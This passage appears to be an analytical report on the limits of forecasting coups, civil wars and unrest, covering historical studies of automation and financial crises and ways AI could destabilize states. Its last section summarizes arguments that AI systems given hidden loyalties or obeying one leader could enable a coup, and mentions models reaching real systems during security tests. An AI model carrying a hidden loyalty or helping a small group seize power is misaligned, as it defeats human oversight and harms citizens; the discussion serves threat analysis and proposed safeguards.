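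Small events can change these expectations. By 1978 almost all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove President Acheampong, but meeting without him would have aroused suspicion. Acheampong then sent a general a letter criticizing the military command structure, according to *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of Singh's book. The general used the letter as a pretext to call a series of meetings, the last of which ended in a bloodless coup. No early-warning system would have coded a letter about army administration as a sign of danger.

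Secrecy makes coups harder still to forecast. A president's security service looks for the same signs as the forecaster and has better access. Governments often arrest plotters who leave clear traces, so the coups that go ahead tend to be those that left few. International Crisis Group's *How Do You Forecast a Coup?* reports that Turkey had only an estimated 2.5% chance of a coup before the attempt of July 2016. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* notes that the January 2019 attempt was Gabon's first in more than 50 years. Neither case proves the forecasts wrong, since one coup attempt would be expected among 40 countries that each had a 2.5% chance.

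But some of the information that officers use is public. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models mass protest as a signal that every member of the elite sees and knows the others have seen, which makes it easier for them to act together. Forecasters can see protests too, which may be why the Duke University team's protest data were useful before the Thai coup of 2014.

Knowing where people's loyalties lie also narrows the possible outcomes. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that ideology mattered more elsewhere. When young Japanese officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, some generals seemed ready to support them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. After that, hardly anyone of importance could take the rebels' side. An observer who understood the emperor's standing could have predicted how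 the revolt would end if the emperor intervened, though not when it would begin.

*The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) reports that its statistical model predicted 80% of successful coups in the region. That is a high share for events that plotters try to hide. How far it counts against the theory depends on the number of false alarms, since a model that always predicted coups in the most coup-prone countries would also predict many of them correctly.

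### When everyone reads the same signals

Civil wars last longer than coups and leave more data, but the people fighting them keep adapting. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) argue that violence mostly grows out of recent violence, through retaliation, repression and the time armed groups need to regroup. They forecast monthly deaths from 2018 to 2024 in about 50 countries with frequent conflict. Adding income, population, regime type and ethnic diversity to data on recent deaths reduced the average error by only 0.2%. Without the data on recent deaths, the error was 30% higher.

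In their simplest illustration, violence this month is a fraction *ρ* of last month's plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ.

A forecast made *h* months ahead therefore leaves a share 1 − *ρ*^(2*h*) of the variation in violence unexplained. If *ρ* is 0.8, that share is 36% at one month and 93% at six. The shock *ε* cannot be predicted from earlier death counts, but someone who knew that a ceasefire was about to collapse could predict part of it.

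Another reason to expect forecasts to fail, according to Chadefaux and Schincariol, is that the participants respond to the same signals as the forecaster. If attacks usually follow a certain pattern of troop movements, the army will learn this and reinforce the area, and the rebels will attack somewhere else. A model fitted to past attacks then relies on a pattern that no longer holds. When governments or aid agencies act on the model's forecasts, the participants react to the forecasts as well.

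This is plausible, but their test does not measure it, because the test compares sets of variables and contains no case in which someone changed plans because of a forecast. They also included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, and they say their findings may not apply to new conflicts in peaceful countries, where there is no recent violence to extrapolate.

### Warnings that change the outcome

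A correct forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten countries a 50% chance of civil war, and diplomats respond by preventing three of the five wars that would have occurred. Only two countries go to war, so the forecaster seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5. If the forecaster refits their model to these results, it will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are. Later warnings will be weaker, so governments may do less and more wars may occur.

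*Performative Prediction* (2023) treats this as one case of a general problem, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when rebels seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. The announcement will come true if enough officers believe it.

Such a forecast is not necessarily impossible to get right. Suppose the risk without any response is 50%, and the share of breakdowns that governments prevent equals the probability the forecaster announces. An announcement of 50% lowers the risk to 25%, so it is too high. An announcement of 25% lowers the risk only to 37.5%, so it is too low. The forecast that comes true is the solution of

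*p* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*),

which is 33%. To find it, though, the forecaster has to predict how officials will respond as well as how the country will behave without their help.

Successful prevention can explain only a small part of the poor record. The task force model did not yet exist in 1995 to 2004, so nobody could have acted on its 233 false alarms for those years. Some governments may still have noticed the same dangers independently. In Yugoslavia, officials had an accurate warning and did very little in response.

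### The case for modest expectations, and the replies

Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann, political scientists who study civil war, argued in *Science* in 2017 that their field should expect less from forecasting. A civil war is harder to predict than an election, which has fixed rules, a known date and a short list of candidates, because it involves a shifting set of groups that break rules and react to each other in unexpected ways. Cederman and Weidmann doubted that larger data sets and more computing power would overcome this difficulty without better theory. They thought that news and social media might show rising tension, but that predicting the place and month of a rare outbreak is much harder.

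Most forecasters would accept much of this. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, agree that the exact timing of a coup is generally hard to anticipate, and aim to identify where one is likely. That aim is compatible with the threshold theory. In Kuran's first society, no spark could start a revolution, while in the third a small one would be enough. If wealth, repression or the type of regime affects which society a country resembles, forecasters can rank countries by risk without knowing when the spark will come.

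Others think that forecasting is still a young field and that pessimists are wrong to call it impossible. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, tested Fearon and Laitin's well-known model of civil war, fitted to data up to 1999, on the next ten years. At a probability cut-off of 10%, it caught 15 of 40 onsets and raised 245 false alarms. They argue that monthly data and models built for forecasting do much better. Fearon and Laitin's model was a weak benchmark, because it was meant to explain wars, not forecast them, and the test gave it no new data for a decade. Still, the comparison shows that some past failures came from crude tools.

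Forecasts based on news text are the best evidence that some of the remaining errors can be reduced. Mueller and Rauh used only articles published before the month they were forecasting and still found some signal for hard onsets, though not nearly enough to date a revolution. Chadefaux and Schincariol object that news often describes events after they have happened, so it may only seem to predict them, but that objection does not apply to this test.

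It is less clear whether theory can add more. In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) forecast communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders, for each season of 2020. Variables suggested by environmental and political theories improved a basic model that ignored past violence, but made no real difference once the model included it. Mittermaier and Gottwick conclude that theory is more useful for interpreting a forecast than for making it more accurate. But their test used variables that researchers already had. Kuran's theory points to the gap between what people want and what they think others want, which forecasters hardly ever measure.

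### Telling a permanent limit from a shortage of data

Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asked whether today's errors come from inadequate models and data or from a limit on what can be predicted. If models and data are at fault, he reasoned, forecasts should improve step by step. Published forecasts of hard onsets would show that improvement most clearly, because persistence inflates other scores. A long plateau in their accuracy would suggest a limit but not prove one, because most systems use similar data and could all be missing the same information.

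Coup plotters usually know when they intend to strike, so a good informant could often reveal the date of an attempt. But even the plotters do not know whether other officers will follow. In Iran and Russia, the revolutionaries misjudged how close they were to revolution, so no source inside the opposition could have supplied the date.

The cleanest way to test whether social influence limits prediction would be to run history several times from the same starting point. Nobody can do that with a country, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did it with music, in an experiment that Macy and Evtushenko cite. The researchers put people into separate groups that chose among the same songs, and people could see only the choices made in their own group. Different songs became hits in different groups. Better data on the songs or the listeners could not have fully predicted the hits,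 so social influence alone can limit prediction. Choosing a song carries none of the risks of joining a revolt, so the size of that limit in politics remains unknown.

Surveys could help measure hidden opposition. Kuran noted that polls could in principle reveal it, though ordinary citizens have little reason to pay for them. Researchers could ask people in many countries what they privately want, how many others they think agree, and how many would have to protest before they joined. They would need to protect respondents, for example by asking how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. They could then seal the answers and compare them with the large protests of the next few years, which are common enough to give a result sooner than revolutions would. If countries with much hidden opposition had no more of these protests than others with similar incomes, governments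 and news coverage, measuring it would not help forecasters.

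## Historical studies: unrest after new machines and economic crises

A large economic shock may make a revolt more likely, even if nobody can predict what will trigger it. Economists have looked for this effect in the past events that most resemble an AI shock: the spread of machines that replaced workers, banking crises, and deep cuts in public spending. They mostly wanted to explain unrest rather than forecast it, and very little of the unrest they studied brought down a state.

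### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 riots broke out in the farming villages of Kent and soon spread across England. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The unrest became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name the rioters signed on their threatening letters.

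One of the rioters' main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, often for farm sales, and through agricultural surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes in their data, riots occurred in 26.1% of those with a known machine and 13.6% of the rest.

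This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but they had not had less unrest before 1830. Using these soil differences, Caprettini and Voth estimated that each extra machine led to about 6.5 extra riots. The simple comparison, adjusted for other differences between parishes, gives fewer than 0.4.

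The larger figure is probably much too high. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them. If only about one machine in nine was advertised, each advertised machine represents nine machines in total, and the effect per machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

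The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those close to them, where displaced labourers could more easily find other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

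The threshing machine's effect on unrest took decades to appear. The machine was invented in 1786 and spread faster after 1810, but the riots began only in 1830, after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. They then spread within months. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The state survived, and in 1832 Parliament widened the right to vote, a reform that some historians attribute partly to the riots.

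The rioters may also have achieved some of what they wanted. According to an earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–13, had less success. Frey, Berger and Chen note in *Political machinery* (2018) that the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's forces in the Peninsular War in 1808.

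### Robots and votes

Unlike most of the Swing rioters, workers who lose out to machines today can vote, and the studies of industrial robots have found effects on elections, not riots.

Frey and colleagues asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the US presidency in 2016. They estimated the growth in exposure to robots in each of 722 local labour markets:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs in 2011) × (rise in robots per 1,000 US workers in that industry, 2011–2015).

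They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The table shows how much larger the Republican gain was in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

| Method | Extra Republican gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.3 |
| Adjusted for population, industry, trade and state | 0.4 |
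| Also using each area's mix of industries in 1980 | 0.9 |

The average gain was 5.9 points, so robots account for at most a modest part of the difference between counties. Frey and colleagues prefer the third estimate because the industries an area had in 1980 are less likely to reflect its recent economic troubles. They also ran a check using the spread of robots in Europe, but the result was too imprecise to be useful after all the adjustments.

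They also calculated that if exposure had grown by 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, and if she had lost that state, Trump would still have become president. In such a close election, almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the result.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It estimated each person's exposure from the pace of robot adoption in their country and the kinds of jobs that similar people in the region had held before robots spread. According to a summary by Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage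 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. This difference is large relative to average support for these parties, which was about 5%.

The main weakness of this measure is that it does not record whether anyone lost a job to a robot. People with high estimated exposure also differ from others in age, education and where they live, and these differences may themselves affect how they vote. The result still held after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration and traditional values.

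Left-wing parties did not gain from automation, although they usually promise more help to people who lose their jobs. An earlier paper by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, *We Were the Robots* (2019), discusses possible reasons and cites an experiment in which participants chose to dismiss more immigrant workers when layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring. People angry about automation may therefore direct their anger at something else. Trump promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing but barely mentioned technology, so a forecaster who watched for protests against robots would have missed automation's effect on the vote.

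In both studies the effect appeared within a few years and changed votes without causing a state to break down. But the shock was small, since the United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per 1,000 workers in 2015. If the threshold models are right, a shock ten times as large could have much more or much less than ten times the effect.

### Politics after banking crises

The most comprehensive evidence on economic shocks concerns financial crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014, along with 103 crises in which a country's banking system suffered runs or heavy losses. It compares recessions that came with a banking crisis to ordinary recessions and to other very deep ones.

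The table shows the estimated change in the far-right vote five years after each kind of recession began. The figures are approximate percentages of the earlier vote, with standard errors in brackets.

| Type of recession | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a banking crisis | +33 (9) | +38 (10) | +36 (7) |
| Ordinary | +8 (4) | +22 (4) | +9 (5) |
| Very deep, without a banking crisis | +12 (12) | +26 (7) | +29 (25) |

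A rise of a third would take a far-right party from 6% of the vote to 8%. The far left did not make similar gains. The average number of riots, general strikes and anti-government demonstrations also rose, from about 1.2 a year in the five years before a crisis to almost 3 a year in the five years after it.

Funke and colleagues conclude that financial crises are more disruptive than other economic disasters, perhaps because voters blame politicians for them and resent bailing out banks. Their evidence is strong for the comparison with ordinary recessions since 1950, but weaker for the comparison with other very deep recessions, where the estimate is so uncertain that the effects after five years could be equal. Mass job loss caused by AI could have similar effects without any bank failing if voters react to the depth of a recession, but it might not if they react to bailouts.

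The effects began to fade after about five years, and almost all had disappeared after ten. In the meantime, governing became harder. After crises since 1950, the governing parties' share of the vote was about four points lower than usual, and parliaments had about one more party. Governments often responded to the crisis with bailouts, but Funke and colleagues suggest that divided parliaments then slowed further action and the recovery.

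Most of these democracies survived their crises, but Germany's did not. The Nazis won 18% of the vote in 1930 and more than 40% in March 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor, and a dictatorship followed. Germany and Italy account for part of the rise in extremist voting between the wars, so the evidence on how a crisis can end a democracy comes from very few countries.

These results also make it more likely that the 2008 financial crisis, and not only elite overproduction, helped cause the rise in protests that Turchin had forecast. But the usual increase after a banking crisis is far smaller than the tenfold rise in the United States.

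### Budget cuts

A crisis often leaves a government short of money, and the cuts that follow can themselves cause unrest. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, using counts of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions drawn from the *New York Times*. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when public spending was rising as a share of GDP, 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about four when the cuts reached 5%. Tax rises had little effect.

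A recession could cause both budget cuts and unrest. To isolate the effect of cuts, Ponticelli and Voth looked at those that seemed to follow the example of nearby countries, since governments tend to copy their neighbours' budget policies. By this method, a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 extra incidents per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the ordinary regression. They suggest the gap arises because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. That is plausible, but neighbouring countries also share economic and political troubles, and the method may not fully remove the effect of these. The true effect of cuts could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

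The unrest usually came in the same year as the cuts. In France, most protests against the 1995 austerity plan followed within weeks of its presentation to parliament. Most of the extra incidents in the study were demonstrations, riots and strikes. Countries averaged only about one attempted coup or revolution every 18 years, so the study provides little evidence about whether cuts can bring down a state.

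In a 2011 version of *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth found that governments often quickly reversed budget policies that had led to unrest. The more detailed findings are fragile. The 2011 version reported similar effects on unrest in democracies and autocracies, whereas the later version found a clear effect only in full democracies. The later estimate for other regimes is so imprecise that the effect there could be just as large.

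### Whether these studies could have forecast unrest

All of these researchers already knew when the unrest had happened. Caprettini and Voth knew that riots broke out in 1830 and only had to explain why some parishes had them and others did not. A forecaster with the same data in 1820 would have picked out many of the same places but would not have known that the riots were ten years away.

The recorded machines would have been of limited use even for predicting where riots would happen. About 5% of parishes had one. If a forecaster had predicted riots in exactly those parishes, about a quarter of the predictions would have been right, but they would have included only about one in ten of the parishes that had riots. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A complete list of machines would have done better. The study's other variables would have helped too,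 but one of the most informative was distance from the village where the riots began, and nobody could have known in advance which village that would be.

This is consistent with the finding that machines caused riots. A cause can double the risk of a riot and still be a poor predictor if most places with riots lack it or appear to lack it.

Budget cuts are easier to use in a forecast because governments announce them. But in Ponticelli and Voth's model, much of the explained variation comes from differences between countries and from years that were turbulent across Europe, and a forecaster would not know in advance which years those would be. Ponticelli and Voth also found the link between cuts and protests in a second dataset that included countries outside Europe and more recent years. This makes the link more credible, but they re-estimated it on the new data and did not test whether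 the original model could predict that data.

Funke and colleagues' results come closest to a usable forecast. A banking crisis is visible when it happens, and its political effects build up over several years. In 2009 a forecaster could have used earlier crises to predict more protests, weaker governments and a larger far-right vote in the countries affected, but not which government, if any, would fall. A fair test would fit the model only to data up to 2007 and compare its predictions with the following decade. Funke and colleagues did find that their results on far-right voting held when they excluded the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

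### Technologies that caused little unrest

The studies of machines have the same selection problem as post-mortems on intelligence failures. Researchers chose the Swing riots because they were the largest wave of unrest in English history, and they looked for the political effects of robots partly because of the recent success of Trump and the radical right. Few people study technologies that displaced many workers without much political trouble.

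Frey and colleagues mention some of these quieter cases. In the twentieth century, American telephone operators, railway telegraphers and dockworkers lost their jobs to automation, but most workers could move into better-paid jobs as manufacturing and education expanded. Caprettini and Voth themselves say that unrest caused by technological unemployment has so far been "a rare event".

The thousands of parishes all belong to the same episode, so comparing them does not solve the selection problem. The studies of banking crises and budget cuts handle this problem better because they include cases whether or not unrest followed.

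Caprettini and Voth suggest that threshing machines were so disruptive because they took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties and created no skilled jobs, since women and boys could run them. These are reasonable warning signs to look for in other technologies, including AI, but they come from a case in which riots did occur. To test them, researchers would need to list technologies by a fixed rule, such as the share of workers displaced within ten years, before checking which ones led to unrest.

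## How AI could destabilize a state, and what has been observed

No state is known to have broken down because of AI, so researchers have no equivalent of the Swing riots to study. Academics, officials and company leaders have described how an AI shock could lead to a breakdown. Some also worry that surveillance could make a state look calmer than it is. Each argument has several steps, and by late 2026 most of the evidence was about the early ones.

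### Mass job loss

In this argument, AI systems take over work that firms now pay people to do, so firms hire fewer people or dismiss some. The people affected spend less and pay less tax, and more of them claim benefits, so the government has to borrow more or cut spending. In Ponticelli and Voth's data, deep cuts often came with protests. For the state to break down, the protests would also have to overwhelm the police or divide the people who run the country.

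Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI might do more lasting damage to employment than earlier machines did. People still had to decide what to calculate after calculators took over arithmetic, but AI may eventually compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. Kulveit and colleagues add that the damage could begin early, because students and employers have less reason to invest in training for a profession if they expect AI to take it over.

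The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the United States, the lower figure would mean roughly ten million more people out of work. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's position then shifted. In January 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May he suggested that workers might become ten times as productive by focusing on the tenth of their job that AI could not do. In June he returned to the gloomier view and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

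Much of this disagreement, including the conflict between Amodei's own statements, is about how much more people will buy when work becomes cheaper. The number of workers an industry needs is the amount its customers want divided by the amount each worker produces. If AI lets each accountant do ten times as much work, no jobs are lost as long as customers want ten times as much accounting, but half are lost if customers want only five times as much.

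In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also found that unemployment had risen no faster among people whose jobs consist largely of tasks that customers automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. If AI were replacing workers, unemployment should have risen fastest in those jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within the next year.

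This is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. McCrory's employer sells AI and might welcome evidence that it eliminates no jobs, but its chief executive has mostly argued the opposite, and anyone can check the official statistics. The comparison of occupations could still miss some of the damage Amodei predicted, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so assign no occupation to graduates who have never had a job.

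McCrory's explanation is that AI remains very uneven, so no occupation on the US Labor Department's list consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles. That is only partly reassuring, since a firm can cut staff without automating anyone's whole job. If AI did half the work of ten people, five could do the rest. Amodei's forecast also runs until May 2030, so the headline's claim that he "was wrong" is premature.

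Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reached a similar conclusion that October. She wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) that there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market", but that the nature of work was changing and the change would probably accelerate. According to IMF research she cites, AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies. These figures include jobs that AI would make more productive, so they are not forecasts of job losses. In one possible early sign of an impact, the IMF found that demand for workers in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer vacancies would hurt people looking for their first job before they hurt anyone already employed.

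Even if Amodei is right, mass unemployment does not always bring down a state. In 2013 more than a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in both Greece and Spain. Both countries had large protests and new radical parties, but neither had an instability onset. However, people there could expect jobs to return when the economy recovered, unlike workers whom AI had permanently replaced.

### The French school blockades

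France had large and violent protests in the autumn of 2026, so it is a useful place to check whether AI was already contributing to unrest. High-school pupils in the Paris region began blockading their schools in mid-September, and the movement soon spread nationwide. By 6 October the authorities had closed hundreds of schools, and the police had made more than 6,100 arrests. The interior minister said 715 officers had been injured, according to ABC News' *Protesting pupils blockade French high schools again, testing a weekslong movement* (2026).

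The pupils protested about summer heat, rats, exhausting timetables, and shortages of desks, chairs and staff. None of these complaints had to do with AI. Police tactics angered some parents and teachers, and trade unions called on workers to march in support. In November pupils were still demanding reform ahead of a general strike (Euronews, *Students block high schools across France ahead of general strike*, 2026) and better learning conditions (CNA, *French students block dozens of schools*, 2026).

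The French pupils had obvious grievances of their own. Protesters do not always name the cause of their troubles, as the studies of robots and voting suggested, but no one had measured a wave of AI job losses that could explain these grievances. At most, AI may have contributed slightly and indirectly. The Bank of England thinks borrowing for AI may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide, which would leave indebted governments with less money for schools. But it attributes much of the recent rise in French borrowing costs to uncertainty about France's own budget and politics.

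The French case shows the risk of blaming AI for unrest just because the unrest occurs while AI is spreading. A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that AI would cause youth unrest in a rich democracy within two years could have counted these blockades as a success, but would have been wrong about the cause.

### A financial crash

AI could also cause a crisis by disappointing investors, even if it never took anyone's job. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres because they expect AI to earn far more than it does today. If those earnings fall short, share prices drop and some borrowers cannot repay. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell other assets, and banks that lent to them lose money and lend less. A recession follows, and governments with large debts of their own can do little to soften it.

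The way companies finance AI could spread such losses. Suppose a cloud computing company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend $10 billion on that company's data centres. The cloud company expects more revenue, which helps it borrow. If the developer's customers then spend less than expected, the cloud company may lose both its investment and the revenue it needed to repay its debts.

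The IMF examined 14 deals of this kind made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the deals involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if the firms that received this money spent all of it on keeping their promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new lenders.

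The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, called the financing of these interlinked deals "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these companies' debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments do not appear on the companies' balance sheets, which makes it harder for lenders to judge whether the companies could meet them all.

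These fears had a small test in the week before the Bank's report, when companies on the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where many technology firms are listed, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the swings worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank found little effect on other markets and judged the British financial system resilient. This shows that investors can absorb a large fall in AI shares, at least when it is brief. A fall lasting months could force many more investors to sell.

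Whether a crash would destabilize politics probably depends on whether it reached the banks, since Funke and colleagues found much weaker political effects after ordinary recessions than after banking crises. In the adverse scenario of the IMF's latest stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF still judged the world's banks resilient overall.

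Neither institution gave a probability or date for a crash, so no one can score these warnings as forecasts. They describe what could go wrong and how badly, which is what a regulator needs. To estimate the chance that a government falls, someone would also need to know how likely a crash is and how often crashes of that size bring governments down.

### Cyberattacks on essential services

AI can search software for weaknesses faster than people can, and can write the programs that exploit them. An attacker could use it to shut down electricity, hospitals or payments. Most people would treat a disruption of a few hours as an ordinary failure, but if it lasted for weeks, shops might run out of food and the state might be unable to pay its soldiers and police. Georgieva warns that people might also lose confidence in the financial system after a failure at one critical point, even if engineers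 soon repaired the fault.

Software companies already have much less time than they used to have to fix a weakness before attackers use it. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, they had almost no time in more than 70% of the cases reported in 2026. In 2021, that share was less than half as high, and companies typically had close to 300 days.

In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued security fixes at a record rate in the following months, but that there had been no comparable increase in attacks by late September. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless expected attacks to grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders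 can.

Chismon soon proved right. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with programs that security experts had designed to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission. But the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the AI gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. The intelligence alliance was therefore right that attacks would increase within months, but AI had sped up ordinary hacking more than it had transformed it.

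In a more serious incident in October, government sites around the world went offline after AI found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind millions of websites. The US National Security Agency told organizations to fix the problem immediately or disconnect. *Chain-reaction chaos threatens to unleash new risks on the world* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that people at leading AI companies put the chance of a bigger attack in the coming months far above 50%. These people may know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but "bigger" is so vague that many different events could prove them right.

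None of these incidents is known to have threatened a government's hold on power. Losing a website for a few days embarrasses a government but does not stop it from governing. The most relevant earlier case is Costa Rica, where a criminal gang disabled much of the government's tax and customs systems in 2022 and called for its overthrow. The president declared a national emergency, but the government survived. One case cannot show how a poorer or more divided country would cope, or what would happen if an attack stopped pay and food deliveries at the same time.

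Most attackers also do not want to bring down a state. Criminals want ransoms, which victims can pay only if their banks are working, and spies usually want to stay unnoticed. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals. The danger to governments therefore comes mainly from hostile states, perhaps during a war, and from attacks whose damage spreads further than the attackers intended.

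In December 2026 the NCSC described a further jump in AI's ability to attack computer systems, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its head expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. This forecast can be scored because it has a deadline, but a minor attack on a water company would fulfil it as fully as a national blackout.

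VandeHei's main fear is a chain reaction, in which one shock sets off others before anyone can respond. The idea is reasonable, because linked shocks are more likely to coincide. Suppose a major cyberattack and a crash each have a 10% chance in a given year. The chance of both is 1% if they are unrelated, but 4% if an attack would raise the chance of a crash to 40%. The Bank of England also sees a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system will cause trouble at once. But VandeHei bases his expectation of serious disruption by 2028 largely on conversations with executives, investors and officials. Nobody has measured how strongly one AI shock would raise the risk of another.

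### Seizure of power

Anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs many others to cooperate. Soldiers must occupy buildings, officials must carry out decrees, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to remove the lawmakers, who voted against martial law within hours.

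Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organization Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three ways in which a small group could gain control of such systems:

- A head of state could order the armed forces and the civil service to use AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when an order is illegal.
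- The people who build AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which would remain after a government had put them to use. If AI helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people in a company or a government could keep for themselves AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and colleagues point out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions. A plotter might therefore need to control only part of an automated army, as long as the rest did not intervene.

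The more people a plotter needs, the less likely it is that all of them will cooperate. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing or reporting the plot, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* people cooperate is 0.99^*n*.

| People the plotter needs | Chance that nobody refuses or reports the plot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | less than 1% |

In practice, people's choices depend heavily on one another. In Singh's account of coups, officers try to join whichever side they expect the others to join, for fear of ending up on the losing side. AI could help a plotter here too, because an army of machines that all obeyed one person would follow orders regardless of which side seemed likely to win.

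The argument depends on the plotter being able to rely on the AI. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials would not build independent power bases or act on personal convictions, provided someone succeeds in controlling them. Controlling them is still difficult. The Bank of England cites recent incidents that illustrate this, and Martin reported in September that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. AI soldiers that misunderstood an order or accidentally exposed the plot would cause a plotter as much trouble as human soldiers who refused orders.

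Better control of AI would remove this protection and could make coups easier unless developers also decide whom AI should obey. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders inspect important systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable models. If governments and companies adopted these rules, AI soldiers might be harder to recruit for a coup than human soldiers.

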